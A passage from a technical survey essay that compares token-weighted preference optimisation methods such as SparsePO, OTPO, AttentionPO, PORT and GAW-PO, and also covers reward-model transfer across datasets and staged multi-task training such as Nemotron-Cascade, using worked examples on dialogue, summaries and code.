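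Zhang and colleagues used the scores only to choose between programs, not to train the policy that wrote them. If the average were used as a training reward, a policy could raise it by adding simple functions that are almost certain to be correct. Rewarding the change in score from one function to the next, as $\delta$ does from one token to the next, would avoid this, because a function that leaves the chance of success unchanged would receive no reward.

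## Which tokens decide a preference in each task

Giving tokens different amounts of credit helps only if the right tokens get it. In each pair below, a single word or symbol spoils the rejected response. The replies answer a question about a wine stain, the summaries describe a post in which a roommate called Omar broke a laptop, and the function must check whether a bag weighs at most 20 kilograms.

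| Task | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Blot the stain, then soak the shirt in cold water. | Blot the stain, idiot, then soak the shirt in cold water. |
| Summary | My roommate Omar broke my laptop and won't pay for it. | My roommate Carl broke my laptop and won't pay for it. |
| Code | `return weight <= 20` | `return weight < 20` |

Removing the insult, correcting the name or changing `<` to `<=` would repair the response, so these tokens cause the failure. Other tokens may only correlate with it. If most failing programs in a dataset happen to use one-letter variable names, a training method might give those names a high weight, even though renaming the variables would not make a failing program pass.

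The insult is easy to spot because it would be rude in almost any reply. "Carl" is wrong only because the name in the post is Omar. The `<` sign is correct in many other programs, and a test reveals the error only if it uses a weight of exactly 20. A method that judged each token in isolation could find the insult but not the other two mistakes.

### How SparsePO weights tokens

Ordinary DPO counts every token equally in its loss, even though its implicit token rewards become uneven during training. In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou and colleagues give each token two weights. One applies to the token's log-ratio and the other to how far the policy has moved from the reference model at that position. Write $q_t$ for the log-ratio at position $t$, and $k_t$ for the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for every possible token there. The loss is

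$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u - \delta)\big]$$

where

$$u = \beta\Big(\sum_{t \in y_c} m_t\, q_t - \sum_{t \in y_r} m_t\, q_t\Big), \qquad \delta = \beta\Big(\sum_{t \in y_c} n_t\, k_t - \sum_{t \in y_r} n_t\, k_t\Big)$$

If every $m_t$ is 1 and every $n_t$ is 0, this is ordinary DPO. If all the weights are 1, it is TDPO, an earlier token-level version of DPO. The $\delta$ term lowers the margin when the policy diverges from the reference model on the chosen response and raises it when the policy diverges on the rejected one.

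In the luggage example, suppose the log-ratios are +1.0 for `<=` and +0.2 for the `20` after it, and −1.5 for `<` and −0.6 for the `20` after it. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal weights, $u$ is 0.33. If the mask gives the operators a weight of 1 and both `20`s a weight of 0, $u$ is 0.25. Making the correct `20` less probable after the faulty operator then no longer increases $u$, as it can in DPO.

Christopoulou and colleagues get the weights in two ways. The simpler version, MaPO, measures how strongly the reference model's internal units respond to each token, compared with the rest of the response. It needs no extra training. The full version learns a mask from the reference model's internal representation $h_t^{(l)}$ of the token at each layer $l$:

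$$m_t^{(l)} = \max\big(0,\; h_t^{(l)} \cdot w^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\big), \qquad m_t = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_l v_l\, m_t^{(l)}\Big)$$

The optimiser adjusts $w^{(l)}$, $b^{(l)}$ and $v_l$ together with the policy. The weight is exactly zero whenever the sum is negative, which makes the mask sparse. The two sets of weights, $m_t$ and $n_t$, can share one mask or have separate ones. Separate networks for chosen and rejected responses led to overfitting. The developer discards the mask after training.

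The derivation behind this loss assumes that a token's weight depends only on the prompt and the text before it. Since `<` and `<=` follow the same text, they would get the same weight, so the mask would mark the position where the programs diverge, not the wrong operator. The derivation also divides by the weight, so it doesn't cover weights of zero.

The optimiser adjusts the mask to lower the preference loss. A token can therefore get a high weight because it helps predict which response was chosen, even if it did not cause the choice. In the earlier example, giving weight to one-letter variable names would help lower the loss.

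### SparsePO's results by task

Mask sparsity is the share of tokens with a weight of zero, so at a sparsity of 0.8, four in five tokens contribute nothing to the loss.

| Task | Starting model | Training pairs | Mask sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 Large | Film reviews that a classifier sorted by how positive they were | From about 0.8 early on to as low as 0.2 |
| Dialogue | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | HH-RLHF | Best at 0.6 to 0.8 |
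| Summaries | GPT-J, 6 billion | TL;DR | Best at 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Code | StarCoder, 1 billion | The model's own MBPP programs, sorted by tests | Best at 0.2 to 0.4 |

**Sentiment.** The policy had to continue film reviews positively. At moderate KL divergences, MaPO scored higher than DPO on the sentiment classifier. The learned masks let the policy move further from the reference model with little or no loss of reward. In one review, the separate reward mask picked out "watch it again", while TDPO gave some weight to every token. The phrase is a plausible sign of a positive review, but Christopoulou and colleagues did not test whether removing it would change the classifier's score.

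**Dialogue.** Christopoulou and colleagues tested the dialogue policies on reasoning and instruction following. The SFT model averaged 7.22, DPO 5.74 and SparsePO with a shared mask 6.65, so both methods of preference training made the model worse on these tests. Nearly half of SparsePO's advantage over DPO came from one multi-step reasoning benchmark, and most of the rest from a smaller drop in instruction following. These scores don't measure whether the policies' replies became more helpful or less harmful.

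The paper suggests that high sparsity suits helpfulness because a toxic word is enough to get a response rejected. This explanation fits the insult example and many of the harmlessness comparisons, but it fits less well when one reply is more helpful because it is clearer or more complete, since no single word would account for the difference.

**Summaries.** The policies wrote five summaries for each of 120 posts. SparsePO's summaries shared more words with the reference summaries and were closer to them in meaning, with similar variety. But they scored lower on EDNA, a measure that combines variety with whether the post supports the summary. Christopoulou and colleagues interpret this as a loss of faithfulness and diversity. All the methods performed about equally at a sampling temperature of 1.

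The gain in relevance could hide the kind of error in the example pair. Changing "Omar" to "Carl" leaves ten of the summary's eleven words unchanged, so a measure of word overlap barely falls, although a person who had read the post would notice the error at once.

**Code.** Christopoulou and colleagues sampled 100 programs for each MBPP training problem and kept the 183 problems with at least two passing programs and one failing one. They trained on random pairs of one passing and one failing program. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

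| Method | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.22 | 38.41 | 17.83 | 59.60 |
| DPO | 14.61 | 46.34 | 21.36 | 62.40 |
| MaPO | 14.12 | 42.07 | 20.93 | 62.20 |
| SparsePO, shared mask | 14.15 | 42.68 | 20.92 | 64.80 |
| SparsePO, separate masks | 14.39 | 44.51 | 19.81 | 62.00 |

DPO had the best pass@1 on HumanEval and beat every masked version on all of these measures except MBPP pass@100. The pairs here came from the model's own programs, unlike in the CodeContests experiment, where DPO solved nothing. On MBPP pass@100, the shared mask solved 12 more of the 500 problems than DPO, but on HumanEval it solved 6 fewer of the 164. The MBPP result could mean that the mask made programs more varied, but it is odd that the same benefit did not appear on HumanEval.

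### Does code leave few tokens free?

Christopoulou and colleagues argue that masks for code should be less sparse because many tokens have to be right. A wrong function signature, indentation or return value can stop a program from working, though there is more freedom in choosing variable names.

Many tokens are necessary for a program to pass, but a necessary token need not decide a preference between two programs. In the luggage example, the function would fail without `return`, but `return` appears in both versions, so it can't explain why one is better. Low sparsity may mean only that training failed to find the tokens that decide the preference, which Christopoulou and colleagues acknowledge are hard to identify.

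Strict syntax also can't explain why summaries did best in the same range as code, since most facts in a summary can be worded in several ways. The paper's other explanation for both results is that running correctly and summarising correctly are less well-defined standards than the others. This is hard to accept for code, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't, and only the cause of that result is uncertain.

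Some of the freedom in code also involves several tokens at once. Consider the correct function:

```python
def fits(weight):
    return weight <= 20
```

Renaming `weight` to `w` in both places doesn't change what the program does, but renaming it in only one place makes the program crash. If we change one occurrence at a time, each therefore looks essential, even though the choice of name is free. A separate weight for each token cannot represent this dependence between the two occurrences.

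The comparison between tasks is also weak evidence because each task had a different starting model and dataset. The mask takes the reference model's internal representations as input, and these differ between Pythia, GPT-J and StarCoder. Training for summaries also updated only a small set of added parameters. Any of these differences could affect which sparsity works best.

For code, sparsity moved by only about 4 to 6 percentage points during training, while for sentiment it fell by up to 60. The code mask was trained on only 183 problems, so it may have stayed close to its starting point. If so, its sparsity depends more on StarCoder's representations than on the nature of code. DPO, which has no mask, did better on HumanEval, so 0.2 to 0.4 may only be the range in which the mask did the least harm.

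### Weights tested on chat and summaries

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) introduce OTPO in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*. The method gives more weight to tokens that have a counterpart in the other response. They reason that the parts most relevant to the question are likely to appear in both responses, while padding is more likely to differ.

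Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Here, the cost $M_{ij}$ is the distance between the model's representations of chosen token $i$ and rejected token $j$, and $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that links them. OTPO finds the links that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} M_{ij} + \epsilon_1 \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij} + \epsilon_2\big(\mathrm{KL}(\Gamma\mathbf{1}, \mathbf{1}) + \mathrm{KL}(\Gamma^{\top}\mathbf{1}, \mathbf{1})\big)$$

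A token's weight is the sum of its links. The first term favours links between similar tokens, the second spreads the links out, and the third keeps each token's weight close to 1, its weight in DPO. OTPO then rescales the weights so that each response's weights sum to the length of the shorter response.

In the wine-stain example, this method would probably favour other words over "idiot", the cause of the preference, because "idiot" has no counterpart in the polite reply. It could work better on the summaries and programs, where each wrong token has a close counterpart, although the harmless words around it have even closer ones.

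OTPO still improved on DPO in chat when win rates were adjusted for response length. With Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on UltraFeedback prompts, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 53.37 percent, compared with 48.14 for DPO. Its raw win rate was lower than DPO's, at 47.58 percent compared with 51.52, and its responses were about a sixth shorter. In three other combinations of model and dataset, the length-controlled gains were between 0.5 and 1.7 points.

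Most of the 5.2-point gain over DPO in length-controlled win rate came from giving the two responses equal total weight, rather than from finding important tokens. When Li and colleagues kept the totals equal but gave all tokens within a response the same weight, the win rate was 52.60 percent, 4.5 points above DPO. Optimal transport added another 0.8 points.

On TL;DR, GPT-4o compared summaries from 3-billion-parameter policies with those of their starting model. OTPO's win rate was 8.6 points higher than that of the next-best method, which also equalises length. However, the researchers counted summaries above a certain length as losses, so brevity directly affected the scores. Testing a version of OTPO with equal token weights would show whether transport helps more with summaries than in chat.

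**Attention during judging.** Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, ask the reference model which of two responses is better. They then look at the model's attention, the numbers that determine how much it draws on each earlier token when producing its one-letter verdict. Tokens with more attention get more weight in training. The method, AttentionPO, works in four steps:

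1. The reference model judges the pair twice, with the responses in a different order each time and without seeing the preference label.
2. The program records the attention from the verdict to each response token in the last layer and averages it over the two orders.
3. It resets the first token's weight to the average, because models tend to give initial tokens a lot of attention regardless of their content.
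4. It scales the weights so that they add up to the length of the response.

Equal weights would turn this into ordinary DPO, so comparing the two is a better test of token placement than comparing OTPO with DPO. Huang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B and used GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | Arena-Hard (%) |
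|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT version | DPO | 22.88 | 17.70 | 6.54 | 38.54 |
| | OTPO | 24.24 | 14.43 | 6.22 | 46.31 |
| | AttentionPO | 21.55 | 20.23 | 6.52 | 49.72 |
| Instruct version | DPO | 49.02 | 44.72 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| | OTPO | 51.26 | 44.65 | 6.91 | 52.60 |
| | AttentionPO | 60.77 | 58.29 | 7.19 | 52.06 |

AttentionPO beat DPO on five of the eight scores and OTPO on six. Its gains on AlpacaEval with the Instruct model were large, but the other results were mixed. The researchers did not test summaries or code.

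For the SFT model, most of the tokens with the highest average attention weights were words such as "Yes", "No", "True" and "False". These words often answer a question, so they could well decide a preference. For the Instruct model, the token with the highest average weight was "(Note", which opens a bracketed note and had almost the same average weight in chosen and rejected responses (0.127 and 0.128). This token seems unlikely to determine which response was better. A high attention weight means that the judge used a token, but the verdict might have been the same without it.

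**Resistance to wrong labels.** Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, want to limit the damage when a dataset marks the wrong response as chosen. They suspect a label error when the policy finds the rejected token unusually probable and the chosen token at the same position unusually improbable. PORT ranks all the token probabilities in a batch, with $F_{c,t}$ and $F_{r,t}$ as the percentile ranks of the chosen and rejected tokens at position $t$. The weight is

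$$w_t = \gamma\, e^{-\rho\,(F_{r,t} - F_{c,t})}$$

The paper's overview of its method omits the minus sign, and without it suspicious positions would get more weight instead of less. The later equation includes the minus sign, which fits the theory.

Under this theory, tokens should get lower weights when their labels are likely to be wrong and have a large effect on the model. PORT's ranks roughly approximate that combination, with a correlation of 0.45 on 8,752 tokens. Comparing tokens by position also causes problems in chat. In the wine-stain pair, the insult pushes the rest of the rejected reply to later positions, so the method would compare "then" in one reply with part of the insult in the other.

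The researchers reversed 30 percent of the labels in AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset. With Llama 2 7B, PORT's win rate was 67.6 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for DPO. With Qwen3-4B, it was 53.6 percent, compared with 46.3 percent. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the share of safe responses rose from 45 to 56 percent with 20 percent of labels reversed, and from 38 to 53 percent with 40 percent reversed.

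With the settings used ($\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$), every weight is between 1.11 and 2.02. PORT therefore gives every token more weight than DPO does, which resembles raising $\beta$ by about half. A DPO run with this higher $\beta$ would help separate this effect from the choice of tokens. The results may not carry over to code, where weak tests cause repeated label errors rather than random reversals.

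### Weights tested on code

**Agreement between gradients.** *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) reduces the penalty on some tokens in the rejected response and doesn't reweight the chosen one. It calculates a gradient for each rejected token, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that token more probable. It then compares this gradient with the gradient for the chosen response and with the average gradient for all chosen responses in the dataset. If the token's gradient points in a similar direction to either, penalising the token could also make good responses less probable, so the token gets a smaller weight.

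The score $s_t$ is the larger of the two agreements, and the weight is

$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so all weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore never gives a token zero weight, though SparsePO can, and it reduces the penalty on every token, even the worst, by more than a quarter.

In DPO, a beginning that both responses share cancels out of the margin. Reducing weights only in the rejected response prevents full cancellation. If a shared token has a weight of 0.5 in the rejected response, half of its log-ratio remains in the margin, and training makes that token more probable. This is useful if the shared beginning is sound, as in the luggage function, but it also reinforces a bad approach that both programs take.

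Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 209,000 general preference pairs. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, compared with 41.02 for DPO. On LiveCodeBench, GAW-PO scored 24.78 and DPO scored 21.36. But GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high. When both methods used that rate, they performed similarly at the larger values of $\beta$, so GAW-PO's weights may not be responsible for the average gain of about one point.

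DPO and GAW-PO differed much more when $\beta$ was small. DPO worked best at around 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002, where GAW-PO did best. Dutulescu and colleagues then tested whether the choice of tokens mattered at 0.002. One control gave every rejected token GAW-PO's average weight of 0.489, and another assigned random weights between 0 and 1. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add more tests to the older HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks.

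| Benchmark | Gradient weights | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.01 | 28.01 | 26.15 |
| MBPP+ | 59.11 | 55.85 | 54.20 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 76.63 | 76.71 | 76.61 |
| Average of all 11 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

Equal weights prevented the collapse, so much of the benefit came from reducing the overall penalty. Gradient weights then added about 2 points on LiveCodeBench, 3 on MBPP+ and 13 on HumanEval+, but nothing on MATH. The code gains are the best evidence here that it matters which tokens in a program get more weight, and they count against the idea that nearly all of them should be weighted equally.

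The size of the HumanEval+ gain is less certain. Another version of GAW-PO used separate averages for two groups of chosen responses instead of one average over all of them. Its HumanEval+ score fell to 63.01, close to the result for equal weights, but returned to about 75.6 with four or eight groups. Because the score fell by 12 points after this change, the gain may depend on something more fragile than finding the right tokens.

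In one of the paper's three examples, a chemistry answer, "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. In another, the marker that opens a code block has a high weight because the prompt asked for no extra text, but a low weight where the prompt had no such instruction. The weights therefore depend on context, as they must to pick out "Carl" or `<`.

The weights took about 63 GPU-hours to compute, compared with about 40 for a training run, but developers can reuse them for later runs on the same data.

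*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate set of token weights for each reward, because a program can succeed in one respect and fail in another. In one of the paper's examples, a response contains an SQL query that has the right format and runs, but returns the wrong result because it uses `>=` instead of `>`. The response should get credit on some tokens for its format and a penalty on others for the wrong result.

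Their method, MRTPO, works with reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs. For each reward, the policy processes its own response twice, with and without the information used to check it. For the format, this is the required format. For a query that doesn't run, it is the error message, and for the result it is a correct query. MRTPO measures the distance $d_t$ between the two sets of next-token probabilities at each position. With $\bar d$ as the average distance over the response, a token's weight is

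$$w_t = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\frac{d_t}{\bar d}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a token whose prediction changes ten times as much as average has a weight of 5.5, and one whose prediction doesn't change has 0.5. MRTPO multiplies each reward's advantage by these weights and adds the results for each token. In the example, most of the penalty for the wrong result goes to `>=` and the number after it.

Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO mainly with GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward separately before adding them. They did not compare it with DPO. Since MRTPO's weights average 1 over a response, the comparison mainly tests how credit is divided among tokens. Average accuracy on SQL rose from 67.32 to 68.60 percent with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.55 to 73.15 percent with a 7-billion-parameter one. Only the 7-billion model's gain is clearly larger than the variation between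 runs. On instruction following, the averages rose by 1.2 and 0.7 points with two other models.

The method requires information about why a response failed. For code, an error message or a correct query is often available, but crowdworkers who pick the better chat reply don't usually explain their choice.

### Checking whether a weight tracks the cause

A direct check would be to edit the tokens with the highest weights and judge the response again. Rafailov and colleagues did something similar in reverse when they inserted two errors into a summary of a job offer and looked at DPO's implicit rewards. A fuller test would use many responses with naturally occurring errors and include edits to an equal number of low-weight tokens for comparison.

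For code, the test should start with failing programs, because changing almost any token in a passing program can cause a failure. A researcher could replace a high-weight token with several plausible alternatives, leave the rest unchanged and run the program's tests each time. If high weights mark the tokens that cause failures, these edits should repair more programs than edits to other tokens.

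A mask that regularly includes the faulty token is much stronger evidence that the method can pick out the fault if the mask is sparse. Suppose a failing program has 50 tokens and only one needs to change. At a mask sparsity of 0.3, 35 tokens have a weight above zero, so a random mask would include the faulty one 70 percent of the time. At a sparsity of 0.8, it would do so only 20 percent of the time.

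In chat, people could compare the original reply with a copy that lacks a high-weight phrase, without knowing which is which. For summaries, they would also need the post, and the edits should include harmless changes such as synonyms. An LLM judge could handle more examples, but for AttentionPO it should be a different model from the one that supplied the weights, because otherwise the same error of judgement could affect both the weights and the check.

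If a program takes the wrong approach, changing one token alone will rarely fix it. The researcher could instead change a token, let the policy rewrite everything after it, and measure how often the new programs pass. This would show whether the original token had made a correct solution less likely.

To test whether accurate weights also improve training, researchers could shuffle the weights among the tokens of each response and train another policy. Shuffling keeps both the total and the spread of the weights, unlike the equal-weight controls for OTPO and GAW-PO. If the new policy did just as well, the original placement of the weights would not have mattered.

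Token weights apply only to text in the response, so they can't identify an omission. A summary may be worse because it never mentions that a roommate refuses to pay, and a function may fail because it lacks a check for empty input. To test whether the omission matters, a researcher would have to add the missing text, then judge the summary or run the function again.

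## Training one model for all three tasks

Most of the experiments so far train a separate policy for each task, but people expect one assistant to chat, summarise and write code. Training is cheaper if what a model learns on one task also helps with the others. If it doesn't, the developer needs data for every task and a way to add each skill without losing the rest.

### Reward models on unfamiliar data

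A reward model can perform poorly even on a chat dataset other than the one it was trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others that cover the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The table shows the percentage of labels that an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model matched in three helpfulness datasets.

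| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61.0 percent on HH-RLHF, 18 points lower than on its own dataset. Part of this drop probably comes from noisier labels in HH-RLHF, because even the model trained on HH-RLHF reached only 72.6 percent there. It is fairer to compare the two models' scores on HH-RLHF, where the HelpSteer3 model's advantage over guessing was about half that of the model trained on HH-RLHF.

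Training on a different dataset lowered scores by 5.2 points on average across both qualities and two families of models. The datasets differ in several ways, so the cause is unclear. For example, preferred replies average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in HH-RLHF, and the labels come from different annotators with different instructions.

Le and colleagues were mainly interested in *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small reward model learns from a dataset's labels and then labels more pairs for a larger one. The small model's mistakes added only 1.2 points to the average loss in transfer, and a penalty that kept the larger model's internal representations close to their original values reduced this to 0.2 points. The other 5.2 points remained even when the larger model was trained on the dataset's own labels. If a reward model fails on a new kind of prompt, the developer should therefore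 collect labels for those prompts before paying for better labels on the old ones.

A few thousand new labels may be enough if the reward model has had broad training first. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained a generative reward model in two steps:

1. The model reads a prompt and learns to write two responses to it, which requires no preference labels.
2. The model reads a prompt with two responses and learns to answer "A" or "B", depending on which one the label prefers.

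Each step used 400,000 examples from Unified-Feedback, a general collection. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries. With 3,000 labelled pairs, the model reached 75.6 percent accuracy, compared with 77.8 percent for a reward model trained on all 92,000 pairs.

This is a large saving in labels, but it doesn't show that a reward learned from chat works on summaries, because the general data already included summaries. Wang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by changing the unlabelled data in the first step, then fine-tuning each model on 5,000 labelled summary pairs:

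| Unlabelled data in the first step | Accuracy on summaries (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4 |
| General, including summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

Much of the benefit transferred from other tasks, whose data raised accuracy by 11 points. Including summaries added another 4. In the main experiment, the second step also used labels from Unified-Feedback, so the model had probably been trained on some labelled summaries before the 3,000.

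Training a reward model on one task can also improve its judgement on another. Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, using only pairs of programs. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, accuracy rose from 80.6 to 83.0 percent in chat, from 75.0 to 79.9 in mathematics and from 73.6 to 76.9 in code, while safety hardly changed (96.5 and 96.4).

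But Skywork was already a general reward model. Training it on code slightly improved its judgement of chat, which doesn't show that a model could learn to judge chat from code alone. AceCodeRM-7B, another reward model for code, scored only 66.7 percent on chat, though it started from a different model. CodeScaler's gain may come partly from training pairs that included solutions to the wrong problem, since checking whether a response answers the question is also useful in chat.

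Skywork's general training was much less useful in the opposite direction. Policies trained with Skywork as the reward wrote fewer correct programs than policies trained with tests. A developer who needs one reward model for several tasks could sensibly start from a general one, add preference pairs from each task and test the result on every task.

### Policies on unfamiliar data

A policy might carry its training over to a new subject even if a reward model does not. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained policies on a source domain and tested them on a target domain:

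- **Summaries:** from Reddit posts (TL;DR) to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.
- **Advice:** from questions on a Reddit forum for engineers to questions on one for cooks.
- **Safety:** from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm.

Training started from the pre-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. For summaries and advice, GPT-5-nano compared each output with a reference from the dataset. The table gives Llama's percentage win rates for summaries. For the last three rows, a larger "teacher" model wrote the training summaries.

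| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT and DPO on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| SFT and PPO on Reddit | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| SFT and GRPO on Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| SFT on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts | 72.4 | 44.2 |
| SFT on the teacher's summaries of news | 95.7 | 83.4 |
| SFT and DPO on the teacher's summaries of news | 95.8 | 78.5 |

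Preference training on Reddit posts improved summaries of news articles, even though the training data contained no comparisons of news summaries. DPO, PPO and GRPO each raised the win rate on news articles by more than 20 points over SFT.

DPO and GRPO did about equally well on news, but DPO did much better on Reddit posts, the source domain. Its gap between the two domains was therefore larger, at 31.8 points compared with 3.8 for GRPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from this that DPO specialises too much in its source, but GRPO's smaller gap is no advantage because it comes from a lower score on Reddit posts. PPO's negative gap is even less of a success, because its policy got worse on Reddit posts while training on them. The researchers attribute this partly to PPO's instability.

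Data for the target domain made the biggest difference. The researchers had the teacher summarise the news articles, then marked its summaries as chosen and the dataset's own summaries as rejected. SFT on the teacher's news summaries raised the win rate on news to 83.4 percent, compared with 44.2 percent for SFT on its summaries of Reddit posts. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on news rather than from the teacher's better writing. Training on a tenth of the teacher's news summaries worked just as well, with a win rate of 83.7 percent.

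These win rates probably overstate how well the method works. Nobody compared the teacher's summaries with the dataset's reference summaries before labelling the teacher's as better. DPO trains the policy to write like the teacher and unlike the references, and then another language model judges whether the policy's summaries are better than those same references. A win rate of about 80 percent under these conditions does not show that news readers would prefer the policy's summaries.

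The teacher's data also made the summaries more alike. Semantic diversity, measured on 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts, is 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between summaries of the same text. It was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO on Reddit, but 0.07 to 0.08 after DPO and similar offline methods on the teacher's data. PPO and GRPO retained more diversity on the same data, at 0.22 and 0.25.

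It is more worrying when summaries of different articles sound alike than when summaries of one article do, since the latter share the same main facts. After DPO on the teacher's data, summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all began with "The article discusses". About 10 percent of the policy's summaries followed the teacher's template of stock phrases, compared with about 0.2 percent of human-written ones. The judge did not penalise this, because it was given one summary at a time.

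For advice, there was little improvement to carry over. SFT and DPO on engineering questions raised Llama's win rate on cooking questions only from 61.4 to 61.5 percent. A second judge, instructed to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, gave the DPO policy a win rate of 57.6 percent. For instance, when asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, this policy wrote at length about how the vegetables absorb fat and prevent smoke and fires.

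Safety training transferred poorly between types of harm. Before training, the Llama policy gave safe responses to 32.9 percent of the requests about violence. GRPO raised this to 39.5 percent with a reward model trained on cybercrime comparisons, and to 95.6 percent with one trained on teacher-made labels for the violence requests.

None of these experiments included code. They suggest that what a model learns about good summaries can carry over to new subjects, but that a model trained to refuse one kind of request may not refuse another. A policy trained only on chat or summaries would still need training on code.

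### Training in stages

A developer with data for every task can train on one task after another. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe such a recipe from Nvidia in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They started with Qwen3-8B-Base and a 14-billion-parameter version, carried out SFT on a broad mixture of data, and then ran five stages of reinforcement learning. The table lists the stages in order, with results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The SFT scores are the final scores minus the reported gains.

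| Stage | Source of the reward | Benchmark | After SFT | After all five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. RLHF | A reward model | ArenaHard (chat) | 70.0 | 87.9 |
| 2. Instruction following | Automatic checks | IFEval | 70.8 | 90.2 |
| 3. Mathematics | Rules that check the answer | AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| 4. Code | Running the program | LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.2 | 74.3 |
| 5. Software engineering | Tests, or a model that judges the change without running it | SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 37.2 |

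Each gain combines the effects of all five stages, so the 15-point rise on LiveCodeBench does not measure the code stage alone. RLHF made the model's answers less wordy, which Wang and colleagues believe also improved its reasoning. In an earlier study by the same group, training on mathematics improved code results, and later training on code did not reduce mathematics scores.

Developers train on the tasks in separate stages mainly for practical reasons. Checking a mathematical answer with a rule is orders of magnitude faster than running code against tests, and if a batch contains both, the update has to wait for the slowest check. Responses also vary in length between tasks, and training on one task at a time lets developers choose a suitable length limit, learning rate and order of problems for each.

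A model trained on the tasks in sequence may forget earlier skills. A KL penalty gives only partial protection, because it is usually computed on the prompts of the current stage. During the code stage, a policy could stay close to its reference model on programming problems while its chat replies change substantially.

Wang and colleagues report that later stages rarely reduced scores from earlier ones and sometimes raised them. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 0.7 points over the whole process. But other experiments have found clear losses:

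- SparsePO's dialogue policies became worse at reasoning and following instructions.
- In Karouzos and colleagues' safety experiment, SFT on a teacher's responses made Olmo 3 safe on 95.6 percent of requests about violence. DPO on pairs from the same teacher reduced this to 63.1 percent.
- Llama's win rate on news summaries was 56.4 percent after SFT on news and then Reddit, but only 35.2 percent when SFT on Reddit came first.

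The last result is odd because the policy that did worse on news had trained on news most recently. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the late switch damaged its general ability to summarise. All three declines followed training on fixed examples or pairs, whereas Nemotron-Cascade's policies learned from responses they generated during reinforcement learning. Learning from their own responses may help policies preserve skills, but it doesn't always do so, since the PPO policy that became worse at summarising Reddit posts also learned this way.

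A second version of the recipe includes a repair step. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, acknowledge that scores can fall as the training environments become more complex. For each domain, they use the best version of the model from any point in training as a teacher. In *on-policy distillation*, the current policy writes a response, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at each token. If a later stage has damaged the model's chat replies, an earlier version with better replies can help restore them. The teacher also provides a signal at every token, so a single reward for the whole response does not have to be divided among its tokens.

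The new model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Nvidia had already trained Nemotron 3 Nano from the same pre-trained model. The new model scored 83.5 on a newer version of ArenaHard, compared with 67.7 for Nano, and 87.2 on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 68.3. It did slightly worse than Nano on a test of calling software tools (52.9 compared with 53.8) and on translation from English (84.1 compared with 86.2). These differences reflect all the changes in data and training, so they don't measure the benefit of distillation alone.

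Neither recipe has a training stage for summarisation. Both models may still summarise well because of their general SFT and RLHF, but the main results include no summarisation benchmark to test this.

### Mixing the tasks

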